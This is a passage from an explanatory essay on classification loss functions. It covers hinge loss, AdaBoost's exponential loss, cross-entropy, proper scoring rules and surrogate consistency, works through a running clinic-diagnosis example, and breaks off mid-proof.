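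Most clinics' data are not separable, so the paper introduces a "soft" margin, which some patients may violate. Each patient gets a slack ξ ≥ 0, and the requirement becomes m ≥ 1 − ξ. A patient with a margin of 2 needs no slack, one with a margin of 0.5 needs 0.5, and one with a margin of −2 needs 3.

Cortes and Vapnik first try to minimize the number of violations. They raise each slack to a small power σ and add up the results. With σ = 0.01, a slack of 0.5 becomes 0.993, a slack of 3 becomes 1.011 and a slack of zero stays at zero, so the sum is close to the number of patients with any slack. Cortes and Vapnik call this the number of training errors, although their definition also counts patients who are classified correctly with a margin of 0.5.

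The complete criterion combines this sum with the width of the gap:

½ w·w + C × F(sum of ξ^σ),

where F is an increasing convex function and C sets how heavily violations weigh against a wide gap. With a large C and a small σ, the minimum is a rule that commits the fewest training errors and separates the remaining patients with the widest possible gap.

This is the rule they say they want, but finding it is in general NP-complete. "To avoid NP-completeness of our problem", they set σ = 1, the smallest value for which the solution is unique. The criterion then adds up the sizes of the violations, so slacks of 0.5 and 3 contribute 3.5 instead of about 2. The smallest slack that satisfies the requirement is max(0, 1 − m), so the sum of the slacks is the total hinge loss. Standard methods can minimise this criterion efficiently because it is convex.

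The paper contains several versions of the criterion. In the main text and experiments, F squares the total slack, and Cortes and Vapnik say they discuss only this case there "to simplify the formulas". An appendix gives the plain sum, which is today's hinge loss, and ends with a version that squares each slack separately, as in Wittner and Denker's example with b = 1. Two violations of size 1 are as bad as one of size 2 under the plain sum, but less bad when each slack is squared. Cortes and Vapnik switch among the versions so freely that hinge loss is unlikely to have expressed how much each violation mattered to them.

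Like Widrow and Hoff, they reported their results as error rates. They trained classifiers on 7,300 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service and tested them on 2,000 others. A linear classifier got 12.0% of the test images wrong, and classifiers with curved boundaries got between 4.2% and 4.7% wrong. The error rate was 6.6% for the best two-layer neural network, 5.1% for a specially designed five-layer network, and 2.5% for people. Training was much less closely tied to mistakes. On average, each linear classifier had 200 training images at the edge of the gap or beyond it, but misclassified only 34 of them.

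Cortes and Vapnik switched from counting violations to adding up their sizes for computational reasons, but they kept the preference for a wide gap to improve accuracy on new cases. They point out that even when the training data are separable, allowing some training errors to get a wider gap can give a better classifier.

### AdaBoost and a loss found afterwards

AdaBoost first appeared as a list of steps. In *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1997) start with the more general problem of dividing resources among several options over time, without assuming anything about how well each will do. They solve it by adapting a rule from Littlestone and Warmuth that repeatedly multiplies each option's weight by a factor, and then apply the idea to classification. *A Short Introduction to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1999)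 describes boosting as a way of "improving the accuracy of any given learning algorithm", so the stated aim was to reduce the target loss.

AdaBoost needs a learning algorithm that produces simple classifiers, such as "ill if the temperature is above 38". It starts by giving all training patients equal weights that add up to 1 and then repeats these steps:

1. Train a simple classifier f, which outputs +1 or −1, on the weighted patients.
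2. Add up the weights of the patients it mislabels, and call the sum err.
3. Give the classifier a vote of log((1 − err)/err).
4. Multiply the weights of the mislabelled patients by (1 − err)/err, and rescale all weights so that they again add up to 1.

The final model adds up the votes for and against "ill" and chooses the label with the larger total. Suppose the first classifier mislabels two of ten patients. Then err is 0.2, the classifier's vote is log 4 = 1.39, and the weights of the two mislabelled patients are multiplied by 4. After rescaling, each of the two has a weight of 0.25 and each of the other eight has a weight of 0.0625. The two groups now have equal total weight, so the first classifier would do no better than a coin toss on the reweighted data, and the next one has to label the patients differently to do better.

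No loss function appears in these steps, but they can be derived from one. Friedman and colleagues start with the score F built up so far and ask which classifier f, multiplied by which number c, would lower the total exponential loss most. With the new term, a patient's loss is

e^(−y(F + cf)) = e^(−yF) × e^(−cyf).

The factor e^(−yF) is the patient's exponential loss before this round, and it plays the part of the patient's weight. The factor e^(−cyf) is e^(−c) if f labels the patient correctly and e^c if it does not. With the weights rescaled to add up to 1, the total loss is proportional to

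(1 − err) × e^(−c) + err × e^c.

For any positive c, this is lowest when err is lowest, so the best classifier is the one with the smallest weighted error, as in the first step. (Friedman and colleagues reach the same choice through a quadratic approximation.) Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives err × e^c = (1 − err) × e^(−c), so the best c is ½ log((1 − err)/err). This is half of AdaBoost's vote, but halving every vote doesn't change the predicted labels.

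The new weights follow from the same formula. A mislabelled patient's loss grows by a factor of e^c and a correctly labelled patient's shrinks by the same factor. The ratio of the first to the second is therefore multiplied by e^(2c) = (1 − err)/err, the factor used in AdaBoost's fourth step. In the example with ten patients, c is 0.69, and the average exponential loss falls from 1 to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8.

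Breiman used the exponential criterion in 1997, and Schapire and Singer used it in 1998. Friedman and colleagues credit them with parts of this derivation and connect the criterion with logistic regression themselves. The score that minimises the expected exponential loss is half the logarithm of the odds, so for the patient with a 20% chance of illness it is ½ log(0.2/0.8) = −0.69.

They first justify using exponential loss on the grounds that its minimum is in a sensible place and the algorithm does well on real data. They add that Schapire and Singer had justified it as a smooth upper bound on the zero-one loss, and that it leads to a very modular algorithm, since each round only retrains an ordinary classifier on reweighted data. The loss is also close to the logistic loss for scores near zero. None of these reasons claims that the result for a patient at m = −2 is actually 7.39 times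 as bad as for one at m = 0.

AdaBoost's inventors published the algorithm, with the stated aim of accuracy, before others derived it from the exponential loss, so it is hard to read e^(−m) as a statement of what they wanted. The formula can still correctly describe what the algorithm does. For instance, the exponential loss falls further whenever a positive margin grows, which explains why AdaBoost keeps changing the scores after the last training mistake has gone. But a formula that describes a procedure's behaviour is weak evidence of its designers' purposes, particularly when other descriptions exist. Friedman and colleagues mention accounts of boosting based on game theory and on VC theory, though they consider the resulting bounds too loose to be of practical importance.

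Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani treated the exponential loss as replaceable. Their paper introduces LogitBoost, which builds up a score in stages, as AdaBoost does, but minimises the logistic loss. They found that the two methods had nearly identical error rates on two-class problems.

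## Cross-entropy and proper scoring rules

The logistic loss that LogitBoost minimises is the two-class form of cross-entropy. It comes from a method for estimating probabilities, and its derivation does not involve the number of mistakes.

Suppose the clinic's model gave three past patients probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 of being ill, and the first two were ill while the third was healthy. If the patients are independent, the model's probability for all three outcomes together is 0.9 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.432. This number is called the likelihood, and maximum likelihood estimation means choosing the weights that make it as large as possible.

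With thousands of patients, the product would be too small for a computer to store, so programs use its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. For the three patients the result is −log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log 0.8 = 0.11 + 0.51 + 0.22 = 0.84. Each term is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, which is the cross-entropy loss for that patient. (Logarithms here are natural unless another base is given.)

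The model still computes a score f, and the logistic function turns it into a probability, q = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). An ill patient's loss is −log q = log(1 + e^(−f)), and a healthy patient's is −log(1 − q) = log(1 + e^f). Both equal log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. The score is the log of the odds, log(q/(1 − q)), so a 20% chance of illness corresponds to a score of −1.39.

A model that chooses among several diagnoses outputs one score for each, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

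q_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K)).

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for flu, pneumonia and a cold into probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The cross-entropy loss is then 0.41 if the patient has flu, 1.41 if they have pneumonia and 2.41 if they have a cold. With two classes and scores of f and 0, softmax reduces to the logistic function of f. Language models use the same formula, with one score for every possible next piece of text.

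Now take many patients with the same record, a fraction p of whom are ill. If the model states q for all of them, the average loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which splits into two parts:

- the entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which does not depend on the model
- the Kullback-Leibler divergence, p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise

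For the patients with a 20% chance of illness, the entropy is 0.500. A model that stated 50% would have an average loss of 0.693, and the difference of 0.193 is the divergence. Minimising cross-entropy is therefore the same as minimising the divergence between the true probabilities and the stated ones. In information theory, with logarithms to base 2, the divergence is the number of extra bits per outcome used by a code designed for the wrong probabilities.

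### The gradient for a confident wrong answer

Squared error can also train a model that outputs probabilities. Write the right answer as t, with t = 1 for an ill patient and t = 0 for a healthy one, and let the loss be (q − t)². To train the model, gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. For cross-entropy it is q − t. For squared error it is 2(q − t) × q(1 − q), where the extra factor q(1 − q) is the slope of the logistic curve. For an ill patient the two derivatives are:

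| Stated probability of illness | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.018 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.250 |
| 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.162 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.020 |
| 0.001 | −1.00 | −0.002 |

Under squared error, training on an ill patient whom the model is 99% sure is healthy changes the model's score about as much as training on one to whom it already gives a 90% chance of illness. The loss is nearly flat when the model is confidently wrong, and this flatness caused one of the failures that Wittner and Denker described. Under cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to the score approaches −1 as the model becomes more certain that an ill patient is healthy.

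Squared error on the raw score, as in Widrow and Hoff's machine, has the opposite problem. Its derivative for an ill patient is −2(1 − m), so a single patient far on the wrong side can have an arbitrarily large effect on the weights. Cross-entropy avoids both problems.

### Why neural networks moved to likelihood

In the 1980s, researchers began to train multilayer networks by backpropagation, which computes how the loss changes with each weight. They trained networks to turn text into speech sounds, diagnose illnesses and classify sonar targets, usually minimizing the sum of squared differences between actual and desired outputs. Baum and Wilczek (1987), in *Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks*, proposed treating the outputs as probabilities and following the gradient of the log likelihood instead. They expected this to put backpropagation on "a satisfactory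 conceptual footing" and very likely to make it more efficient.

In their main example, which is also medical, the network takes symptoms as inputs and outputs the probabilities of various illnesses. A patient can have more than one illness, so the loss adds up a two-class cross-entropy for each one. If a diagnosis in the training records was only 70% certain, the target is 0.7, which has the same effect as ten copies of the record, seven labelled with the illness and three without it.

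Baum and Wilczek objected to squared error because it rests on an "ad-hoc definition of error", and they compared gradients to support this. Suppose a network gives a small probability ε to an illness that the patient does not have. The derivative with respect to that output has size 2ε for squared error and 1/(1 − ε) for cross-entropy, the negative log likelihood. With ε = 0.01, these are 0.02 and 1.01, so a network trained on squared error learns very little more from this patient. However, the weights affect the output through the logistic curve, so both gradients shrink as the answer improves. With respect to the score, which is the input to that curve, the derivatives are 0.0002 and 0.01, so cross-entropy's is still about fifty times larger in this example.

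They also noted that researchers at the time commonly replaced the targets 0 and 1 with numbers such as 0.2 and 0.8 because squared error could not drive the outputs all the way to 0 or 1, and that likelihood made this unnecessary. The paper contains no experiment, so the gain in efficiency was a prediction. The tenfold speed-up in Levin, Solla and Fleisher's simulations was early evidence for it.

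Hopfield (1987) arrived at the same loss in *Learning algorithms and probability distributions in feed-forward and feed-back networks*. He wanted to compare ordinary networks with Boltzmann machines, whose units switch on and off at random. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski had already trained Boltzmann machines by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so Hopfield used it for both kinds of network. He called the usual squared error an "arbitrary quadratic criterion". He knew of Baum and Wilczek's work from private communication.

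Hopfield also gave the adjusted targets a possible interpretation. His networks had outputs between −1 and 1, and people usually set the target for a true statement to about 0.8 for convenience. If an output X represents a probability of (1 + X)/2, then 0.8 represents 90%. Early in training, squared error with this target acts like likelihood on records in which every diagnosis has a 10% chance of being wrong. Choosing 0.8 therefore amounts to assuming that error rate, but only until the slopes of the output curves diverge later in training.

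To show the value of probabilities, Hopfield simulated the diagnosis of appendicitis from eight noisy measurements, only four of which carried information. Each network learned from 20 cases and then diagnosed 200 new ones. An imaginary perfect expert, who knew the true probability for any set of measurements, was wrong 8.4% of the time.

| Loss | Information about each training case | Errors on new cases | Disagreement with the expert |
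|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, targets of ±0.8 | whether the patient really had appendicitis | 12.6% | 9.4% |
| Squared error, targets of ±0.8 | the expert's yes or no | 10.5% | 6.4% |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | the expert's probability | 8.4% | 1.4% |

The last network did as well as the expert, but it differed from the others in both its loss and its information, so the experiment cannot show how much the loss contributed. The first two networks used the same loss, and better information alone reduced the error by 2.1 percentage points. Hopfield expected all three methods to perform equally well with a large training set.

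### How little the choice mattered in later experiments

By 2020, nearly everyone trained neural classifiers on cross-entropy. Hui and Belkin knew of few experiments or theoretical results that justified this, so they compared it with squared error in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020). They took published networks for language, speech recognition and images and retrained them on squared error. They kept the settings that earlier researchers had chosen for cross-entropy, except that they raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) and rescaled the loss for tasks with 42 or more classes. They averaged each result over five random starting points.

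Squared error was at least as accurate as cross-entropy on 22 of the 28 tasks: 12 of 14 in language, 7 of 8 in speech and 3 of 6 in vision. Most differences were small, and in 12 of the 14 language tasks the two losses were less than one percentage point apart. The largest gap, 73.2% against 69.4%, was on a data set with only 3,700 training examples. On the largest speech data set, one network got 9.8% of words wrong with squared error and 10.6% with cross-entropy, while another did slightly better with cross-entropy. In vision, only one network did clearly better with cross-entropy.

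Hui and Belkin gave squared error its own learning rate, but the other settings had been tuned for cross-entropy, which gave cross-entropy an advantage. In a second test, they limited squared error to the number of passes through the data that cross-entropy had needed, and squared error still did at least as well on 11 of the 14 language tasks. They concluded that the two losses should be treated equally and remarked that the reasons for cross-entropy's dominance are "not entirely clear". They compared this dominance to the earlier preference for hinge loss. In a 2002 thesis, Rifkin had found squared error and hinge loss essentially equivalent across a wide range of problems.

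Earlier comparisons of cross-entropy and squared error gave mixed results. According to Hui and Belkin, Kline and Berardi found in 2005 that cross-entropy estimated probabilities better with very small networks, while Golik and colleagues found in 2013 that squared error did better when training began from good initial weights. The second result fits the gradient argument. If squared error trains poorly because confident wrong answers hardly move the weights, a network that starts with few such answers should be less affected.

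Later work did not clearly favour cross-entropy. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) reports that networks trained with squared error had similar accuracy on new data to those trained with cross-entropy, but were more robust and gave probabilities closer to the true ones. Its theory covers only idealised, very large networks, though its experiments also include real data. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) adds the two losses, applying squared error only to the scores of the wrong classes. The sum was best or tied for best on 24 of 34 tasks when compared with cross-entropy and rescaled squared error. The paper also notes that squared error usually needs a different learning rate from cross-entropy, so engineers cannot simply swap it in.

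These experiments don't contradict the gradient argument, which is about how fast a network with an S-shaped output learns, not how accurate it is after successful training. But they undermine the belief that cross-entropy is reliably the better stand-in for the error count.

### Losses that make the truth the best answer

Losses on probabilities were useful in weather forecasting long before they were used to train neural networks. In 1950 Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, proposed scoring a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. A forecaster who is paid according to a score might earn more by stating a probability she doesn't believe, and the theory of proper scoring rules describes which scores give her no reason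 to do so.

A loss on stated probabilities is proper if stating the true probability always gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if stating any other probability always gives a higher expected loss. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; final version 2007), Gneiting and Raftery trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good. They treat scores as rewards to maximise, whereas the losses here have the opposite sign, so lower is better.

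Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of illness. The expected log loss for predicting 0.7 is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.611, and for predicting 0.9 it is −0.7 log 0.9 − 0.3 log 0.1 = 0.765. The table adds the Brier score and the absolute error, |t − q|.

| Stated probability | Log loss | Brier score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
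| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the true probability is 0.7, the expected log loss and Brier score are both lowest for a prediction of 0.7. The Brier score is equally bad for predictions of 0.5 and 0.9, because both are 0.2 away from the true probability, while log loss is higher for 0.9, the overconfident prediction.

Absolute error rewards exaggeration, because its expected value, 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, is lowest at q = 1. Squaring the difference puts the minimum at the true probability, 0.7, and no other power does. With a power of 1.5, the best stated probability for this patient would be about 0.84, and with a power of 3 it would be about 0.60.

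The zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper. If the clinic labels patients ill when the stated probability exceeds 0.5, the expected loss is 0.3 for every stated probability above 0.5, including the true one.

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, apply the theory of proper scoring rules to training. They observe that the losses used as surrogates in classification are the primary criteria for estimating probabilities. A clinic that wants few wrong labels would therefore be using log loss as a surrogate, while one that wants good probabilities would be using it as the target loss. They count exponential loss among these losses because it becomes a proper scoring rule once its scores are converted into probabilities.

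### One convex curve for each rule

Many other losses are proper, and a theorem describes all of them. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) gives its history. McCarthy characterised the proper rules for a finite number of outcomes in 1956, Hendrickson and Buehler extended the result in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery completed it in 2007. The commonly used version is named after Savage, who published his version in 1971 and called it "figurative".

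For two outcomes, the theorem works as follows. Let G(p) be minus the lowest expected loss that any statement can achieve when the true probability is p. Under the Brier score that lowest loss is p(1 − p), so G(p) = −p(1 − p), a U-shaped curve that is 0 at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. The loss for stating q is then

- −G(q) − (1 − q)G′(q) if the patient is ill
- −G(q) + qG′(q) if the patient is healthy

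where G′ is the slope of the curve. For the Brier score the slope is 2q − 1, and the two formulas give (1 − q)² and q², as they should.

The reason is visible if we draw the tangent to the curve at the stated probability q. The tangent's height at the true probability p is the expected loss with its sign reversed. For the Brier score, if q = 0.9 and p = 0.7, the tangent's height at p is −0.25 and the curve's is −0.21. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so no stated probability has a lower expected loss than the true one. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other stated probability has a strictly higher expected loss.

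The converse also holds. For any fixed statement, the expected loss is a straight line as a function of p. If stating the truth always gives the lowest expected loss, then the loss from stating the truth at each p is the lowest of these lines. The lower edge of a collection of straight lines is concave, so G, which is its negative, is convex.

The gap between the curve and its tangent is the expected loss added by reporting q instead of p. For the Brier score, the gap is (p − q)². For log loss, whose curve is p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the example, the gap is 0.04 for the Brier score and 0.154 for log loss.

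Any choice of convex curve therefore gives a proper loss. Wanting honest probabilities is a reason to use a proper loss, but not a reason to choose cross-entropy over the others.

### A weighted average over users with different costs

A second theorem shows what choosing a curve involves. Many clinics might use the same stated probabilities but have different costs. We can scale each clinic's costs to add up to 1, with c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a missed illness. The clinic in the running example, with costs of 1 and 10, has c = 1/11. Each clinic does best to treat a patient when the probability of illness is above its c. If the clinic acts on the stated probability q, an ill patient costs it 1 − c when q is at or below c, and a healthy patient costs it c when q is above c.

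Schervish proved in 1989 that essentially every proper loss is a weighted average of these costs over all values of c, with weights w(c) that need not add up to 1. Shuford, Albert and Massengill had obtained a version for smooth losses in 1966. Every clinic with a c of q or more sends home an ill patient whose stated probability is q, so that patient's loss is the integral of (1 − c)w(c) from q to 1. A healthy patient's loss is the integral of c·w(c) from 0 to q.

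For the Brier score, the weight is the constant 2. The integral of 2(1 − c) from q to 1 is (1 − q)², the Brier score for an ill patient. For log loss, the weight is 1/(c(1 − c)). The factor 1 − c cancels, leaving the integral of 1/c from q to 1, which is −log q. In general, the weight at c is the second derivative of Savage's curve, so a loss is most sensitive where its curve bends most.

The Brier score's penalty for a wrong probability measures the loss from the bad decisions it causes. If the true probability is 0.7 and the model predicts 0.9, only clinics with c between 0.7 and 0.9 act differently. For these clinics, a false alarm is between 2.3 and 9 times as bad as a missed illness. They treat a patient they should have sent home, which raises each clinic's average loss by c − 0.7. Integrating this over c with the Brier score's weight of 2 gives 0.04, which equals the difference between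 the expected Brier scores of 0.25 for the prediction of 0.9 and 0.21 for the true probability.

Buja and colleagues derive the weights for the exponential loss as well. The following table scales all the weights to equal 1 for a clinic that considers both mistakes equally bad:

| How bad a missed illness is | c | Brier score | Log loss | Exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as bad as a false alarm | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
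| 10 times as bad | 0.091 | 1 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 99 times as bad | 0.01 | 1 | 25 | 127 |

The zero-one loss puts all its weight on c = 0.5.

The Brier score's constant weight looks neutral only because of how the costs are scaled. It gives about 9% of the total weight to clinics for which a missed illness is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm, and another 9% to clinics for which a false alarm is more than ten times as bad as a missed illness. Log loss instead gives equal weight to each doubling of the cost ratio. Clinics that consider a missed illness one to two times as bad as a false alarm have the same total weight as those that consider it two to four times as bad, or four to eight times, and so on. Because the doublings never end, the total weight is infinite, so nobody can read these weights as the proportions of an actual population of users.

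If the model class contains the true probabilities and the data are unlimited, none of this matters, because every strictly proper loss leads to the truth, which serves every clinic. The weights start to matter when the model has to be wrong somewhere. Suppose the clinic can choose only between two imperfect models. Model A states 0.2% for the 700 patients whose true chance of illness is 2%, and model B states 35% for the 200 patients whose true chance is 20%. Both are right about everyone else. Per 1,000 patients, their total losses exceed the lowest possible by these amounts:

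| Model | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.2% instead of 2%) | 19.8 | 0.23 |
| B (35% instead of 20%) | 10.8 | 4.50 |

Model B has the lower log loss, and model A has the lower Brier score. Model A leads to wrong decisions only for users who consider a missed illness between 49 and 499 times as bad as a false alarm, and log loss gives these users a lot of weight. Model B does so only for users who consider it between 1.9 and 4 times as bad. The clinic, with its factor of 10, makes the same decisions with either model and has the same total cost of 310. In this sense, choosing a proper loss implicitly means deciding which unknown users should bear the model's errors.

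Buja and colleagues argue that because people often cannot state their costs precisely, a loss that averages over the plausible range protects them better than one built for a single exact value. They think log loss and exponential loss may put too much emphasis on extreme costs at both ends, which can leave a model performing badly at both. They suggest choosing weights that peak near the costs of interest, and they expect this to help mainly with simple models such as linear ones. They think AdaBoost most likely succeeds "not because but in spite of its loss function".

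### Why hinge loss gives no probabilities

A model's score f can be converted to a probability q with q = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) for log loss and q = 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) for exponential loss. Both conversions work because the score with the lowest expected loss is different for every probability of illness. For the patient with a 20% probability of illness, that score is −1.39 under log loss and −0.69 under exponential loss, and each loss's formula converts its score back to 20%. *A View of Margin Losses as Regularizers of Probability Estimates* restricts its study to losses that have a different best score for every probability, because this property lets users recover the probabilities from the scores.

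Hinge loss lacks the property. For scores between −1 and 1, its expected value is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 + f) = 1 + (1 − 2p)f, which is a straight line in f. It is lowest at f = 1 when p is above one half and at f = −1 when p is below. Outside that range, the expected loss only rises as the score moves away from it. Within the range, hinge loss equals twice the absolute error of the prediction q = (1 + f)/2, and it exaggerates the probability for the same reason.

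With unlimited data and a sufficiently rich model class, minimizing the hinge loss would give a score of −1 both to patients with a 2% chance of illness and to those with a 20% chance. The clinic should send the first group home and treat the second, but no cut-off on the score can separate them. A support vector machine trained on real data produces a range of scores, but the hinge loss gives no formula for converting them into probabilities.

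This may not matter to someone who needs only the more probable label. Buja and colleagues point out that classification is easier than probability estimation when the model is too simple. Linear models fitted separately for each misclassification cost may each draw a good boundary, even if no single linear model gets all the probabilities right. They treat the support vector machine as apparently the only common method that truly bypasses estimating probabilities.

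### Bernardo's argument for the logarithm

Many losses are proper, so an argument for log loss in particular needs another premise. In 1979, Bernardo proposed that a scientist's conclusions should be judged by "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value" (quoted in Gneiting and Raftery). Such a score is local, meaning it depends on the forecast only through the probability of what actually happened. Bernardo showed that, under some regularity conditions, every proper local score is a multiple of the logarithm plus a term that does not depend on the forecast.

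Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and let s(q) be the loss when the forecast gave probability q to the outcome that occurred. Forecasting the true probabilities p₁, …, p_K must minimise the expected loss p₁s(q₁) + … + p_K s(q_K) among all forecasts whose probabilities add up to 1. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another must leave the expected loss unchanged to first order, so p × s′(p) must have the same value for every outcome. With three or more outcomes, this can hold for every set of true probabilities only if s(p) = −a log p + b, where a and b are constants.

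The argument from locality doesn't distinguish between losses when there are only two outcomes. The probability of illness determines the probability of health, so any loss is local, including the Brier score. With three outcomes, the Brier score is no longer local. Suppose a patient has flu, and one model gave flu, pneumonia and a cold probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while another gave them 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The log loss is 0.51 for both. The Brier score, summed over the three diagnoses, is 0.24 for the first and 0.32 for the second, because it also depends on how each model divides probability between the two wrong diagnoses.

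Gneiting and Raftery call Bernardo's premise "subject to debate" and note that atmospheric scientists had argued for the opposite. Two forecasts might each give tomorrow's temperature a 10% chance of being 20 °C, with the other 90% on 21 °C in the first and on 35 °C in the second. If the temperature turns out to be 20 °C, the first forecast was more useful, but log loss is 2.30 for both. The continuous ranked probability score, which Matheson and Winkler introduced in 1976, adds up the Brier scores for whether the temperature will be at most 15 °C, at most 16 °C and so on, over all possible thresholds. It is proper, and it gives the first forecast a loss of 0.81 and the second 12.15.

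Another problem arises when a model predicts a probability density for a quantity recorded only in round numbers. The model can lower its log loss by putting tall, thin spikes of density on those numbers. According to Gneiting and Raftery, this happened in a 2005 forecasting competition. Scoring the probabilities of the possible recorded values, instead of the density, removes the problem.

The objection about distance is weaker when labels have no natural order, as in most classification problems. But the logarithm's behaviour near zero matters there too. If a model gives one of 1,000 patients zero probability of having the illness she turns out to have, its average log loss is infinite, regardless of its predictions for the other 999. Under the Brier score, that patient adds 0.001 to the average.

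## When minimising the surrogate also minimises mistakes

A clinic that trains on hinge loss, exponential loss or cross-entropy usually wants a classifier that makes few mistakes. Whether minimising the loss achieves this depends on whether the loss is consistent. A surrogate is consistent if the error rate approaches the Bayes classifier's whenever the surrogate risk (the expected surrogate loss on new patients) approaches its lowest possible value. All three losses are consistent, but some that look just as reasonable are not, and consistency is easy to lose when there are more than two diagnoses or when the task is to rank patients.

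### From a heuristic to a guarantee

In *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, Zhang (2004) writes that researchers had mainly regarded convex surrogates as a "computational heuristic" for avoiding an NP-hard problem. Logistic regression was an exception, because statisticians knew that, as a maximum likelihood method, it could reach the Bayes classifier's error rate if its formula for the probabilities was correct. But Zhang saw no practical evidence that it classified better than support vector machines, which had no such justification, and therefore asked whether other losses had the same guarantee.

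A common argument for a surrogate was that it is never smaller than the zero-one loss, so a low surrogate risk implies a low error rate, but this guarantee is weak. At the clinic, the lowest possible hinge risk is 0.128, twice the Bayes classifier's error rate of 6.4%. A model that reaches this minimum has an error rate of 6.4%, but the argument guarantees only that the rate is at most 12.8%, which is little better than the 14.4% from calling everyone healthy. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*, use the same factor of two to show how loose such guarantees can be. Lin's *A note on margin-based loss functions in classification* (2004) also points out that being an upper bound cannot explain how these methods behave.

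Better explanations appeared within a few years. According to Zhang, Breiman was the first to study the consistency of boosting. Breiman showed that with unlimited data, a procedure based on exponential loss approaches the Bayes classifier. Lugosi and Vayatis proved consistency for losses that are differentiable, strictly convex and monotone, and equal 1 at a margin of zero. Exponential loss and base-2 logistic loss meet these conditions, but hinge loss does not. In *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers* (2005), Steinwart proved that several types of support vector machine can learn every classification task in the limit. Lin showed that for almost every margin loss proposed until then, the scores that minimise the risk give the same labels as the Bayes classifier. Zhang proved an inequality that bounds the excess error in terms of the excess surrogate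 risk. Bartlett and colleagues then found the weakest condition on the loss that allows any such inequality, and the tightest possible inequality.

### The surrogate risk of a single kind of record

If the model class contains every function, training can choose the best score for each kind of record separately. It is therefore enough to study patients who share one record and have a probability p of being ill. Write φ(m) for the surrogate loss at margin m. A score f gives the ill patients a margin of f and the healthy ones a margin of −f, so the expected loss is

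C(f) = p × φ(f) + (1 − p) × φ(−f).

This is the conditional surrogate risk. For the patients with a 20% chance of illness it has these values:

| Score | Label | Hinge loss | Exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | healthy | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| −0.69 | healthy | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 0 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | ill | 1.60 | 2.25 |

For the 20% patients, the lowest value is 0.40 under hinge loss and 0.80 under exponential loss. Both occur at negative scores, which give the more probable label. Bartlett and colleagues write H(p) for the lowest value over all scores and H⁻(p) for the lowest value over zero and the scores that give the less probable label. For these patients, H⁻ is 1 under both losses.

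A loss is classification-calibrated if H⁻(p) is greater than H(p) for every p other than one half, where both labels are equally good. If the two values were equal at any other p, a model could get arbitrarily close to the lowest surrogate risk and still choose the wrong label. Despite its name, the condition concerns labels rather than predicted probabilities, and hinge loss satisfies it without producing any probabilities.

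### The bound and its proof

Giving the 20% patients the wrong label raises their error rate from 0.2 to 0.8. In general, the increase is θ = |2p − 1|, the difference between the probabilities of the two labels. The same wrong label raises the surrogate risk by at least H⁻ − H, which is 0.6 for hinge loss and 0.2 for exponential loss. The ψ-transform (ψ is the Greek letter psi) expresses the second increase as a function of the first:

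ψ(θ) = H⁻((1 + θ)/2) − H((1 + θ)/2).

For θ = 0.6, the formula uses p = 0.8, which gives the same values as p = 0.2 by symmetry. For some non-convex losses, the right-hand side is not convex in θ, and ψ is then the largest convex function that never exceeds it.

For a convex, classification-calibrated loss, the best score that does not give the right label is zero, so H⁻ equals φ(0). The table includes the truncated squared loss, max(0, 1 − m)², which is the hinge loss squared.

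| Loss | H(p) | ψ(θ) | ψ(0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 2 × min(p, 1 − p) | θ | 0.60 |
| Truncated squared | 4p(1 − p) | θ² | 0.36 |
| Exponential | 2√(p(1 − p)) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.20 |

The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is that, for every non-negative margin loss, every model and every distribution of patients,

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate risk.

For example, a model trained on exponential loss might give the clinic's 20% group scores just above zero, and so label them ill, while giving everyone else the best possible score.

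1. Write the excess error as an average over patients. A patient with the less probable label contributes θ, and every other patient contributes 0. In the example, 200 of every 1,000 patients contribute 0.6 each, so the excess error is 0.12.
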